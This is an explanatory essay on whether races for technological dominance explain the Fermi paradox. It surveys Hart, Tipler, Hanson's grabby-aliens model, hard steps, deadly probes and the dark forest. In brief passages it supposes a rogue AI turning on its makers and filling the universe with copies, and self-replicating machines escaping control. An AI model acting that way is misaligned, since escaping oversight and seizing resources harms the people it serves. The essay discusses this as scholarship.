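# Could races for technological dominance explain the Fermi paradox?

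## The empty sky and what a race would have to explain

The Fermi paradox is that spreading through the galaxy seems easy, yet there is no sign that anyone has done it. The Milky Way contains roughly 250 billion stars and is about ten billion years old, more than twice the age of Earth. If a tiny fraction of its planets produced species able to build starships, some of those species had a head start of billions of years. Astronomers have found no visitors, no abandoned machinery and no engineering works around other stars.

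In some proposed answers to the Fermi paradox, whoever first gains a powerful enough technology stops everyone else from gaining it. In others, the race for that technology keeps each civilisation at home or ruins it. How much such a race has to explain depends on how surprising it is that we see no other civilisations.

### Fermi's question

The Fermi paradox gets its name from a lunch at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, probably in the summer of 1950. For *Where Is Everybody?*, Jones wrote in 1984 to the three men who had eaten with the physicist Enrico Fermi. Emil Konopinski remembered Fermi's words as "But where is everybody?" and Herbert York as "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?" York and the third man, Edward Teller, both said that everyone at the table knew Fermi meant extraterrestrials; Konopinski recalled only that Fermi's phrasing made them laugh. Teller thought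 little came of the conversation. York remembered Fermi estimating the odds of earthlike planets, life, humans and lasting technology, and concluding that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York also recalled, hazily by his own account, that Fermi offered three possible explanations, none of them competition: interstellar flight is impossible, nobody ever judges it worth the effort, or technological civilisations do not last long enough.

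*The Origin of the 'Fermi Paradox'* (2018) traces the question Fermi asked at lunch separately from the paradox named after him. The argument people now associate with the paradox owes at least as much to the astronomer Michael Hart as to Fermi.

### Hart and Tipler

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from the observation that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He sorted the possible explanations into four groups: extraterrestrials cannot make the trip, choose not to, have not had time, or came and left. He then tried to rule out each group.

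Hart answered the claim that the trip is impossible by calculating that a fusion-powered ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light, and slow down again at its destination, if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. To test whether there had been enough time, he imagined colonies around the hundred nearest stars, each of which later sends out its own expeditions. At a tenth of light speed, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years without pauses, or roughly double that if the pauses were about as long as the voyages. Anyone who started more than two million years ago should therefore be here by now. Two million years is one part in 5,000 of the galaxy's age, and Hart thought it far too much of a coincidence that the first two starfaring species would arise so close together. He concluded that we are probably the first civilisation in the galaxy.

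The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by replacing the colonists with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. These are also called von Neumann machines, after the mathematician who worked out the theory of self-copying automata. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a reply to Tipler, the biologist Ornstein (1982) explained that machines avoid the cost of keeping humanlike travellers alive and are less fragile. The home civilisation also has to build only a handful of probes, since their copies can spread through the rest of the galaxy at no further cost to it.

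Tipler estimated that filling the galaxy would take 300 million years. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) cites the astronomer Jason Wright, who calculates that probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft would reach every star within two billion years. Wright's figure is about three thousand times Hart's, but the galaxy is several times older still. One expander, meaning a civilisation (or the machines it leaves) that spreads from star to star and uses what it finds, should therefore have been enough to fill the galaxy by now.

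Critics have questioned whether self-replicating probes would spread across the galaxy. Copying errors may accumulate until the probes fail. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) answers that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they break down, and that error-correcting codes and a cap on the number of generations could limit mutation. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested in 1983 that some civilisations build machines to hunt the probes, and that real expansion would be slow, more like diffusion. Later simulations found that patchy settlement can leave large empty regions, and we might live in one. Kipping (2026) reviews these replies in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* and finds them largely unconvincing. He cites work in which hunter machines do not greatly reduce the number of probes, and notes that some of the empty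 regions arise because settlers prefer pleasant worlds, which probably matters less to machines. That last point seems fair, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such machines.

### From one galaxy to millions

Hart and Tipler both argued mainly about the Milky Way. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked whether a civilisation could travel between galaxies, and found that this would require surprisingly few additional resources.

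They assume that people can eventually do on purpose anything that happens in nature, and that people can automate any task they can perform. On these assumptions, people could build machines that copy themselves, since bacteria and acorns already do so. From such examples they settle on a replicator of 30 grams, including its control system, but they also consider an older, very conservative design of 500 tons.

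The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a large number of solar collectors around a star that together capture much of its output. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building one from Mercury. A square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface powers the first mining, and the mined material becomes more collectors, which power more mining. If turning rock into a working collector takes five years, dismantling the planet takes 31, with most of it removed in the last four. The schedule looks optimistic, and they mention "worries" about cooling the core without pursuing them. But even ten thousand years would be very short compared with a galaxy's history.

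Fixed launchers then fire probes straight at every galaxy within reach, without hopping from one to the next, and each probe carries only the engine it needs for braking. Because space is expanding, nothing launched now will ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the reachability horizon. For probes travelling at 99% of light speed, this horizon is about 13 billion light-years away. The table gives Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for three kinds of engine. The last two columns show how many galaxies could have sent probes that reached us by now, based on the same calculation in reverse.

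| Braking engine | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches | Could have reached us, launching 2 billion years ago | Could have reached us, launching 5 billion years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 2.6 million | 77 million |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 9.6 million | 245 million |
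| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 17 million | 388 million |

The six hours in the title come from the fusion row and are how long the whole swarm would have to power the launchers. With the 500-ton replicator, the same launches take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still short.

Armstrong and Sandberg make an argument about what known physics permits, not a practical design, and they identify its weakest parts. Small changes in the efficiency of the braking rockets or in the amount of dust between galaxies would enormously increase the resources needed, and ten times more large dust grains would make it hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies. But a failure there would not affect Hart's and Tipler's case, which requires travel only within the Milky Way.

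If the calculation does hold, civilisations from millions of other galaxies could have reached us, so whatever explains the absence of visitors has to work over a far larger number of chances. It is no longer enough to answer that civilisations are fairly common and our galaxy just happens to have none.

Kipping estimates this with a deliberately simple model. Expanding fronts start in random galaxies at a constant rate and move outward at a constant speed while space expands. If X is the average number of fronts that would have reached a given galaxy by today, the share of galaxies already overrun is 1 − e^(−X), which reaches half when X is about 0.7. If the first fronts could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travel at a tenth of light speed, more than half of all galaxies would be overrun by now if more than about one galaxy in a million had launched a front. Because X grows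 with the cube of the speed, the threshold falls to about one galaxy in a billion for fronts moving at nearly the speed of light.

### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson used the same silence to ask about our own prospects. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that visibly fills space: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and expansion into space. We see nothing that has completed all nine, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks. Hanson calls whatever makes the full sequence so unlikely the Great Filter.

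The filter has to be enormous, because the universe we can see contains about a billion trillion stars (10²¹), by Hanson's count. He estimates that there may have been nine hard biological steps, and adds two more hurdles: starting on the right planet and avoiding self-destruction. If one candidate in a hundred gets past each of these eleven, one in 10²² gets past them all, which is roughly rare enough to explain why we see no other civilisations. An explanation that stops nine civilisations in ten accounts for one of those 22 powers of ten.

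Where the filter sits matters a great deal to anyone at step eight. If the hard part was the origin of life, or of complex cells, we have already passed it and may still have a long future. If the early steps were easy, something ahead stops nearly everyone who gets as far as we have. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore hopes the search for life elsewhere finds nothing. Simple organisms would rule out only the earliest steps as the filter. Complex ones would rule out many more and make it likelier that the filter lies ahead. Hanson thought that most of the filter lay in biology, the part he considered least understood. He suspected that physical scientists reached for social explanations because they understood social science least.

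### Three ways to pull up the ladder

A race is a social explanation for the empty sky. Pulling up the ladder usually means climbing it and then deliberately stopping others from following. Here it means that an early winner makes it impossible for others to reach the same position, whether or not it intends to. Writers on the Fermi paradox have at least three different situations in mind, and showing that one is plausible or implausible does not settle the others.

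An expanding civilisation may pre-empt later ones by taking the stars and planets first, so that later civilisations either never arise there or find nothing left to use. This requires no hostility, but it can be deliberate. Armstrong and Sandberg describe civilisations that would each be content to leave the universe empty, but grab it because they fear somebody else will.

In another version, called suppression, newcomers do arise, but an older power might destroy them or just forbid them to spread. Hanson imagines a first civilisation with a strong central government that values an untouched universe and enforces that preference on everyone who comes later, though he thought this would require faster-than-light travel. Armstrong and Sandberg get a similar result without it, from probes that arrived early and carry fixed instructions to stop anyone else from building probes.

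In the third version, the contest takes place inside each civilisation, among its states, companies or factions, and requires no contact with other civilisations. It ends either with a winner that blocks expansion or with no survivors. Hanson mentions these outcomes in passing when he gives us perhaps a one per cent chance of avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonisation. Only this version is a filter in his sense, a step at which civilisations fail on their own, because pre-emption and suppression require some civilisation to have already passed the filter.

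### What each version has to get right

That difference affects whether a version explains the silence. A winner that has taken over the galaxy is a civilisation that spread, so anyone who proposes one still has to explain why we do not see it. Hanson raised this objection to the idea of predatory probes. If colonising takes few resources, a machine that hunts other life would benefit from settling the systems it visits, since that would give it more machines and deny resources to rivals. We should be able to see the result. A contest that keeps everyone at home avoids this problem because it would leave the sky looking as empty as it does.

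Each version of the explanation also has to allow for our existence. Earth has carried life for billions of years, no one has taken the solar system apart, and no one has stopped us from building radio telescopes. If one power silenced the rest of the galaxy, it must have missed us, tolerated us or not reached us yet. Our survival is weaker evidence against such a power than it seems, because we could only find ourselves in a place that had been spared. Races confined to distant civilisations are easy to reconcile with our existence, since they need not affect Earth.

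Hart objected in 1975 that any explanation based on how societies behave has to hold for every civilisation at all times. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet of Vega care only for spiritual contemplation. That may explain why they stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants did a thousand years later, or why the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius and Altair did too. He allowed that one or two civilisations might have destroyed themselves in nuclear war, but found it implausible that all of 10,000 had. An internal race would likewise have to keep ending the same way in every civilisation, because the explanation fails if even one expands. Pre-emption and suppression need only one winner, but that winner has to reach every possible rival in time and then keep control for as long as new ones can appear.

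## The view that the first civilisation to expand prevents later ones

In the simplest version of this view, the first civilisation to expand prevents later ones without planning to or being hostile. Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, asked what would follow if the first life to reach the stars destroys all its competitors merely by growing. He called this solution trivial and rarely discussed, and thought people would find it hard to accept because it implies a future for humanity "even worse than extinction".

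### First in, last out

Berezin starts with a very broad definition of life. He takes a standard list of seven traits and drops or merges those that depend on what an organism is made of or that matter little on a cosmic scale. That leaves growth, which drives life out of its first habitat and eventually into space. The definition doesn't require intelligence, and it covers biological creatures, a planet-sized mind and an AI that has turned on its makers, provided they spread. Something that stops growing or never leaves its planet may still be alive, but Berezin considers it irrelevant to the Fermi paradox because nobody far away could detect it.

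He then replaces the usual probabilities for the origin of life, many-celled organisms and intelligence with two numbers. Parameter A is the chance that life becomes detectable from space within a certain range of Earth. On present evidence it is zero, or slightly more if we count ourselves. Parameter B is the chance that forms of life that arose independently meet while expanding. Berezin argues that nearly the same processes determine both, so unless something stops civilisations late in their development, A and B should be similar in order of magnitude. He says his hypothesis relies on this.

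The writer Isaac Asimov calculated that humans, reproducing at the rate of his day, would need the whole observable universe within 4,200 years. The speed of light would make expansion slower than that, but by the figures Berezin cites, life could still fill the galaxy in 100,000 years and our supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters to which the Milky Way belongs, in 500 million. Intelligent life took 3.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, so the first civilisation to expand would have time to take everything nearby. Berezin expects that it would hardly notice what it destroyed. He compares it to a construction crew demolishing an anthill, with nothing against the ants but no reason to protect them. Even if the travellers were careful, their self-replicating probes probably wouldn't avoid destroying other life.

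Restraint would help only if every civilisation practised it. Sagan and Newman argued that intelligent species would limit their own growth and destroy those that did not, but Berezin sees no way to stop a single bad actor from appearing. One rogue AI could fill the supercluster with copies of itself, and he thinks only its ability to do so matters, not its reasons.

Berezin uses observer selection to explain why no earlier civilisation has destroyed us. He concludes that we must be the first to arrive and will probably be the last to leave, because our expansion would destroy later life or prevent it from developing. Individuals might not want this, but he thinks that forces such as free-market capitalism can lead a society to an outcome that none of its members would choose. He ends by hoping that he is wrong.

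A simple calculation contradicts Berezin's claim about A and B. Suppose that an average of 0.01 expanders arise within the chosen range over all of history. The chance that at least one arises is about 1%, but the chance that at least two do is about 0.005%, two hundred times smaller. The two probabilities are close only if expanders are so common that both approach certainty, in which case we should have seen one. Timing makes a meeting even less likely. If two civilisations start at random dates in a ten-billion-year-old galaxy, and either could fill it in 100,000 years, the chance that the second starts before the first has finished is about one in 50,000.

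This mistake helps Berezin's argument. If expanding civilisations almost never overlap, the first one has no rivals, which is what he wanted to show. But his argument requires that nothing late in a civilisation's development stops it from expanding, a condition he mentions in passing. He criticises other solutions for relying on controversial assumptions such as Great Filters, but assuming that there is no late filter is controversial too. This assumption is easy to miss because his definition of life excludes every civilisation that doesn't expand.

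Observer selection also doesn't show that we are first. It implies only that nobody has reached us yet, and a civilisation several billion light-years away could have started long before we did. It doesn't explain why, if expanders arose easily, none started in the Milky Way billions of years ago, or in another galaxy close enough for us to see. So Berezin's solution still requires expanders to be rare, although he presents it as avoiding that assumption.

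### The machine we might release ourselves

*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a forum post, takes the conclusion about humanity further. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had doubted that even a superintelligent machine could travel faster than light, partly because of the Fermi paradox. The post argues that faster-than-light travel could instead explain the paradox. Other civilisations would normally be able to see an out-of-control AI expanding. But if it could outrun light, it might take over the whole universe soon after its creation, and nobody would evolve anywhere afterwards. Any observers would then have to live before the first such machine, or at almost the same moment as its makers. On this account, we see no sign of other civilisations because humans will be the ones to release that machine.

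The author calls the idea very speculative and lists its main weaknesses. Faster-than-light travel may be impossible, in which case the argument fails. A machine limited to the speed of light would not reach most of the universe for billions of years, so later civilisations would have time to arise there, and some of them would see others. The universe may also be too large for anything that copies itself to fill, however fast it travels. Finally, humanity may not lose control of its machines, in which case our existence would be evidence that such travel is impossible or that this kind of disaster is unusual. A commenter thought the rarity of life was a more likely explanation for the silence, citing in particular the origin of complex cells, which happened only once on Earth.

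Berezin's argument does not require faster-than-light travel, but without it he can't claim that the first civilisation to expand has prevented later ones throughout the universe. How much of the universe it has affected depends on how often expanding civilisations arise and how fast they spread.

### Hard steps

Hanson later modelled this with Martin and two other co-authors in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call the expanding civilisations "grabby", and begin with an older argument about why evolution on Earth took so long.

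In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that evolution had taken about half of the Sun's lifetime to produce us. He saw no reason for the two timescales to be related. If evolution typically needed much less time, we ought to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it typically needs far more time than a star provides, it will fail on nearly every planet and tend to succeed late on the few where it succeeds at all. Carter preferred the second explanation and proposed that the route to intelligence includes a few hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the time available.

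If a planet stays habitable for a time T, and a hard step has an average waiting time a that is much longer than T, the chance that the step happens in time is about T/a. For n hard steps that have to come in order, the chance is about Tⁿ/(n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ), so it rises with the nth power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long as another has 64 times its chance of producing a civilisation, and one that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. On the rare planets that get through every step, each step takes T/(n + 1) on average, however improbable it was, so the steps are spread roughly evenly.

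Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and any particular cell almost never acquires them all in a lifetime. But a body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps, n, from two gaps in Earth's timeline: the about 0.4 billion years between the planet becoming habitable and life first appearing, and the about 1.1 billion years that complex life has left here. If hard steps were all that took time, each gap should be about 5.4 billion years divided by n + 1. The early gap gives n = 12.5, and the time remaining gives n = 3.9. They settle on six as a cautious middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible. The two gaps are weak evidence for this estimate, because they should be about equal but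 differ by a factor of nearly three.

Kipping objected that the model requires the same number of hard steps on every planet. Hanson replied in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that steps vary so widely in difficulty that one number of steps is probably far more likely than the others, even if there are many possible routes.

### Why a deadline would explain our date

If the chance of success rises so steeply with time, most civilisations should arise on planets that last much longer than Earth. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long, so we seem to have appeared very early. Hanson and colleagues find that today's date falls in the earliest 1% of dates at which advanced life should arise if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years and there are at least two hard steps. If they assume six hard steps and cap habitability at ten billion years,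 today's date still falls in roughly the earliest 10%.

Another possible explanation is that planets around small, long-lived stars are nearly all dead, because they suffer from stellar flares and many keep one side permanently facing their star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this works only if advanced life has to follow a path much like Earth's. A large share of planets seem to be ocean worlds, where most of these problems would matter little. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on whether life on ocean worlds can develop technology, which nobody knows.

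They prefer to drop the assumption that early civilisations have no effect on later ones, and cite Berezin. If expanders will soon occupy nearly everything, a civilisation can see an empty sky only if it arises before then. Long-lived planets may last for trillions of years more, but expanders will occupy them for most of that time.

By definition, a grabby civilisation spreads in every direction at a fixed speed until it meets another one, visibly changes the space it holds, and keeps that space unless another grabby civilisation displaces it. New grabby civilisations start at dates that follow the power law, but never inside space that another already holds. To simulate this, Hanson and colleagues scatter candidate civilisations at random through a box of space and time, then delete every candidate that an earlier grabby civilisation would already have reached.

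They don't claim that civilisations usually behave this way, but even if very few did, those few would end up with most of the universe. Species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to spread into empty territory when they could, and those that spread leave more descendants, whatever their motives. When some of them stop, the spread rarely stops everywhere. A commenter on a review of the paper suspected that this just projects modern human habits onto aliens, and asked whether anyone had heard of grabby octopuses or crows. That may be a reason to think expanding civilisations are rare, but it doesn't change what happens once one exists.

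The model has three adjustable numbers. Hanson and colleagues think they can estimate each to within about a factor of four:

- The power in the power law comes from the number of hard steps, adjusted for the fact that the model deals with whole regions of space instead of single planets.
- The rate at which expanders appear comes from today's date. Humans might soon give rise to an expander, so Hanson and colleagues treat our date as typical of when expanders start.
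- The speed of expansion comes from the fact that we see no occupied regions in the sky.

Hanson and colleagues argue that our date is evidence even if our descendants never expand. In their analogy, someone on an unfamiliar planet who judges that they could jump 1.3 metres, instead of the usual half a metre, has learned something about the planet's gravity even if they never jump. Treating our date as typical of all expanders is harder to justify, and most of their predictions about timing depend on that assumption.

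### Why only fast or rare expanders would be hidden

In the model, expanders already hold between a third and a half of the universe when a typical new one starts. Most of the regions they hold would look larger than the full Moon if we could see them. We see none, and Hanson and colleagues explain this by supposing that expanders move so fast that their light arrives only shortly before they do. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits Daniel Varga, a reader of his blog, with making the same suggestion there in 2008.

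A simple illustration shows how fast they would have to be. Suppose space is not expanding, new expanders start at random places at a constant rate, and all of them spread at the same speed v. Take those that started t years ago. Light travels at speed c, so we can see the ones that started within a distance ct of us. Those that started within the smaller distance vt have already arrived. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share that has arrived is (v/c)³, and the share that we could see but that has not yet reached us is

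1 − (v/c)³.

This share does not depend on the number of years t, so it applies to our whole past light cone, all the places and dates from which light could have reached us by now. If civilisations expand at half the speed of light, 87.5% of the expanding civilisations in our past light cone should be visible but not yet here. The share is 27% at 90% of light speed and 3% at 99%.

Even a small share of expanders could be many if the total is large. If an average of N have started in our past light cone, we should expect to see N × (1 − (v/c)³) of them. Given that none has reached us, the chance of seeing none is e^(−N × (1 − (v/c)³)). The table continues the illustration.

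| Speed (share of light speed) | Visible but not yet here | Chance of an empty sky if N = 1 | If N = 10 | If N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 42% | 0.02% | practically zero |
| 80% | 49% | 61% | 0.8% | practically zero |
| 90% | 27% | 76% | 7% | practically zero |
| 99% | 3% | 97% | 74% | 5% |

Pre-emption explains why we see no expanding civilisations only if they are very fast or very rare. If about one has ever started in our past light cone, an empty sky is unsurprising at any speed. If ten have, they would need to travel at nearly the speed of light for us to see none, and if a hundred have, even 99% of light speed probably isn't enough. Three of the speeds in the table are those of Armstrong and Sandberg's braking engines, so in this illustration the choice of engine could determine whether the sky looks empty.

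The illustration ignores that expanders prevent others from arising, which would reduce their numbers. The expansion of space doesn't change the shares as long as each front keeps a constant speed relative to the galaxies around it, as Hanson and colleagues assume. Similarly, in their simulations with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, at least three-quarters of new expanders could already see another one when they started. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit very badly with the fact that we see no expanders, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanders probably move at more than half the speed of light.

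This view assumes that we would recognise occupied space. Hanson and colleagues admit that expanders might change their surroundings only subtly. We could not then infer their speed from the empty sky, but astronomers could look for the faint circular borders of their territory. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) goes further, rejecting the assumption that expanders are conspicuous. The lack of any sign of galaxy-scale energy use would then be evidence against conspicuous expanders but not against machines that spread quietly.

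### What the model does and doesn't explain

Hanson and colleagues calculate from their three estimates that expanders now hold 40–50% of the universe. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Moore (2022), in a review with the same title as their paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, explains that our sky can look empty even with nearly half the universe occupied, because light from the occupied galaxies has not reached us yet.

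The meeting time depends heavily on the model's inputs. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of new expanders first meet another 0.5 to 2.2 billion years after they start. With twelve steps and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years.

None of this explains why the Milky Way is quiet. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that the galaxy is only about 100,000 light-years across. If an expander started 75,000 light-years from us and travelled at a tenth of light speed, we would see it coming for 675,000 years, a tiny part of the galaxy's ten billion. An expander that started a billion light-years away and travelled at half light speed would be visible for a billion years before it arrived. High speed can therefore keep us from seeing distant expanders, but within the galaxy even a slow one would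 be visible only briefly before it reached us. Either an expander has already arrived, or none started in the galaxy until very recently.

In the model, no expanding civilisation has started in our galaxy because there is only roughly one for every million galaxies. The hard steps make this rarity believable. Competition explains only why we exist so early and how the universe could be filling up without our noticing. The model is therefore a weaker answer to Hart and Tipler than it first appears, because its explanation for our own galaxy is still that almost nobody gets this far.

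The model also implies that quiet civilisations, which stay at home, will be hard to find unless very few of them become expanders. Suppose that one in R does. With six hard steps, R must exceed 1,000 for us to expect even one other quiet civilisation to be active anywhere in our past light cone. It must exceed 10,000 for us to expect one ever to have existed in our galaxy, and ten million for us to expect one to be active there now. The figures for active civilisations assume that each lasts a million years.

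A high R would make signals from other civilisations easier to find, but it would be bad news about our future, because we are one of these quiet civilisations. If only one in ten million ever expands, then something stops nearly all of them. Some may prefer to stay at home, but others go extinct or lose the ability to leave. In a Twitter poll by one of the authors, the median answer for humanity was an R of about 2.5. If R is that low, we should expect that no other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. Kipping read the paper as predicting a one in 10,000 chance that we become grabby, but Hanson answered in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that the authors work out the consequences of many possible chances and endorse none of them.

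### Were there any hard steps?

The puzzle about our early date and the rarity of expanders both depend on the hard steps. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) argues that there may not have been any hard steps.

Mills and colleagues take the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, many-celled animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average. Mills and colleagues accept that the hard-steps model predicts this pattern, but they think a step could look unique for reasons unrelated to how improbable it was.

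An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have happened other times, with the evidence since lost. One kind of amoeba, *Paulinella*, took in a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done something similar. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three species had lived and died out more than half a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised their fossils as a second case of this step.

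Some evolutionary steps may have happened only once on Earth because the first success prevented a second. The first organisms to take a step can occupy the available niches before others evolve the same biochemistry. They can also change the environment so that the step can't be repeated. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, and Mills and colleagues borrow the phrase "pulling up the ladder" for this kind of change. Humans may have done something similar if they drove the Neanderthals to extinction, though researchers still debate that. If early winners on Earth blocked later ones, as expanding civilisations do in Hanson's model, then steps that look like rare accidents may have been easy, which would weaken the model's case that civilisations are rare.

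Mills and colleagues offer another explanation for why we came so late. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. In their view, each major evolutionary step could happen only once conditions on Earth allowed it, and may then have been quite likely. They do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they allow that the environmental changes may themselves have been improbable, in which case the hard steps would be geological instead of biological.

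Carter's idea still has defenders. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) continues to trace the case for a Great Filter back to him, while noting the alternative without hard steps. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the model but accepts that the planet caused long delays. About half a billion years passed between the first oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the lasting rise of oxygen in the air, and complex cells existed for more than a billion years before the world was ready for large animals. If h is the time a planet stays habitable and D is the total delay, Watson expects the last of n hard steps to happen, on average, at

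(n × h + D) / (n + 1).

Humans appeared about 80% of the way through a habitable period of roughly 5.7 billion years. The best fit is four hard steps if there was no delay, or between two and three if there was a delay of 1.5 billion years, and one of those is our own arrival. Watson thinks the others were probably photosynthesis and complex cells. He counts humans as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. That seems a good argument against relying on oxygen alone, since there was enough of it for hundreds of millions of years before humans appeared.

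Watson's lower number of hard steps weakens the argument for a deadline but doesn't remove it. If there are two hard steps and planets stay habitable for at most 20 billion years, Hanson and colleagues still place us within roughly the earliest eighth of arrivals. A shorter limit on planetary lifetimes would make our arrival date look less unusual.

If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, pre-emption is much harder to defend. Civilisations should then be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, and if even a small share of them expanded, N in the illustration would be very large. We would have to be in one of the few places that nobody had reached, and even expanders moving at 99% of light speed should be visible in our sky. Something else would have to keep civilisations at home or make them hard to see.

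Astronomers may be able to test this by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If there were no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly find no oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by photosynthesis, although they may find planets with simpler life. Oxygen alone wouldn't prove photosynthesis, because chemical reactions without life can also produce it, so he recommends looking for methane as well. If planets with oxygen from photosynthesis turn out to be common, photosynthesis was probably not a hard step, and it would be harder to argue that expanders are too rare for us to see.

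## The view that older civilisations hold back newcomers

If civilisations are common, pre-emption can't explain why we see no sign of them, but suppression by older civilisations might. A suppressor reacts to newcomers by destroying them, confining them or frightening them into silence, whereas the expanding civilisation Berezin describes destroys other life without noticing it.

Suppression would also meet Hart's demand for an explanation without exceptions, because an older civilisation could force all newcomers to conform. In *The Great Silence*, the astrophysicist and novelist Brin (1983) catalogued the proposed answers to the Fermi paradox and tested them against a similar principle, which he called non-exclusiveness. *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of his paper, explains that civilisations will differ unless some mechanism enforces conformity.

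### Restraint and the means to enforce it

According to Brin's popular essay *Xenology*, Sagan and Newman expected slow expansion because they thought that advanced cultures would stop growing in number and that people who had greatly extended their lives would avoid risks. On these assumptions, the nearest expanding civilisation might not have reached us yet, though Brin thought this was barely possible. Some authors allow up to two billion years for a species to populate the galaxy, but *The 'Great Silence'* gives a figure of only 500 million years after accounting for the galaxy's rotation.

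The restrained civilisations would have good reason to destroy the others, as Sagan and Newman proposed. The 30-gram replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg chose would need only about 140 doublings to match the mass of all the stars in the Milky Way. Science Frontiers reports that some of Tipler's critics warned in 1982 that self-replicating machines would be ravenous and might turn on their makers. Even a civilisation that wanted only its own few stars would want to stop anyone from releasing such machines.

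Berezin's objection about a single bad actor isn't decisive, because an enforcer only has to reach the bad actor before its copies scatter. But this takes outposts all over the galaxy, so the enforcer must have spread about as widely as the expanders it polices and then left almost everything it found untouched.

### Deadly probes

Machines could hold newcomers back. In a version that Brin credits to the novelist Gregory Benford, a paranoid species sends out self-replicating probes that fill the galaxy and listen for new radio traffic. When the probes detect any, they home in on its source with powerful bombs. In Fred Saberhagen's version, a civilisation releases such machines by accident.

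Brin found that deadly probes are consistent with the observations and with non-exclusiveness. If one civilisation in 10,000 is xenophobic enough to build such probes, they can destroy the other 9,999 shortly after each discovers radio. This explanation doesn't require the other civilisations to be rare or uninterested in travel. Any that learned of the danger in time would limit their transmissions, so the probes could silence more civilisations than they destroyed.

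Hanson objected that predatory probes would do better by settling the systems they visit, and the same objection applies here. The designers could forbid settlement, but the probes would have to copy that instruction faithfully for billions of years. Tipler's critics pointed out that radiation could alter a machine's programs and its objectives. A copying error that disabled a probe would die out, but one that made it settle and multiply would spread, because every settled system would build more probes with the same error. One proposed safeguard, a cap on the number of generations, would eventually leave the fleet unable to replace its losses.

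### The dark forest

In the dark forest argument, the galaxy contains many ordinary species instead of the one paranoid species. The argument is named after a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, in which every civilisation is like an armed hunter creeping through a forest at night. It has four premises.

The first is that every civilisation puts its own survival before anything else. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, the physicist Kent (2011) thinks something close to this is our best guess, because all life has presumably evolved to compete for resources and reproduce.

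The next premise is that civilisations keep growing while the supply of matter stays fixed, so they eventually become rivals. Sagan and Newman would deny that civilisations keep growing. The premise also creates a problem for the argument, because a civilisation that keeps growing will spread to other stars and become much harder to hide.

The third factor is mutual suspicion, which is hard to dispel because two civilisations 50 light-years apart have to wait a century for each reply, and no message can prove that its sender is peaceful. Each must also guess what the other believes about it. Kent doubts that our friendly messages would reassure anyone, because an alien who looked closely at Earth would find our intentions "mixed and fickle".

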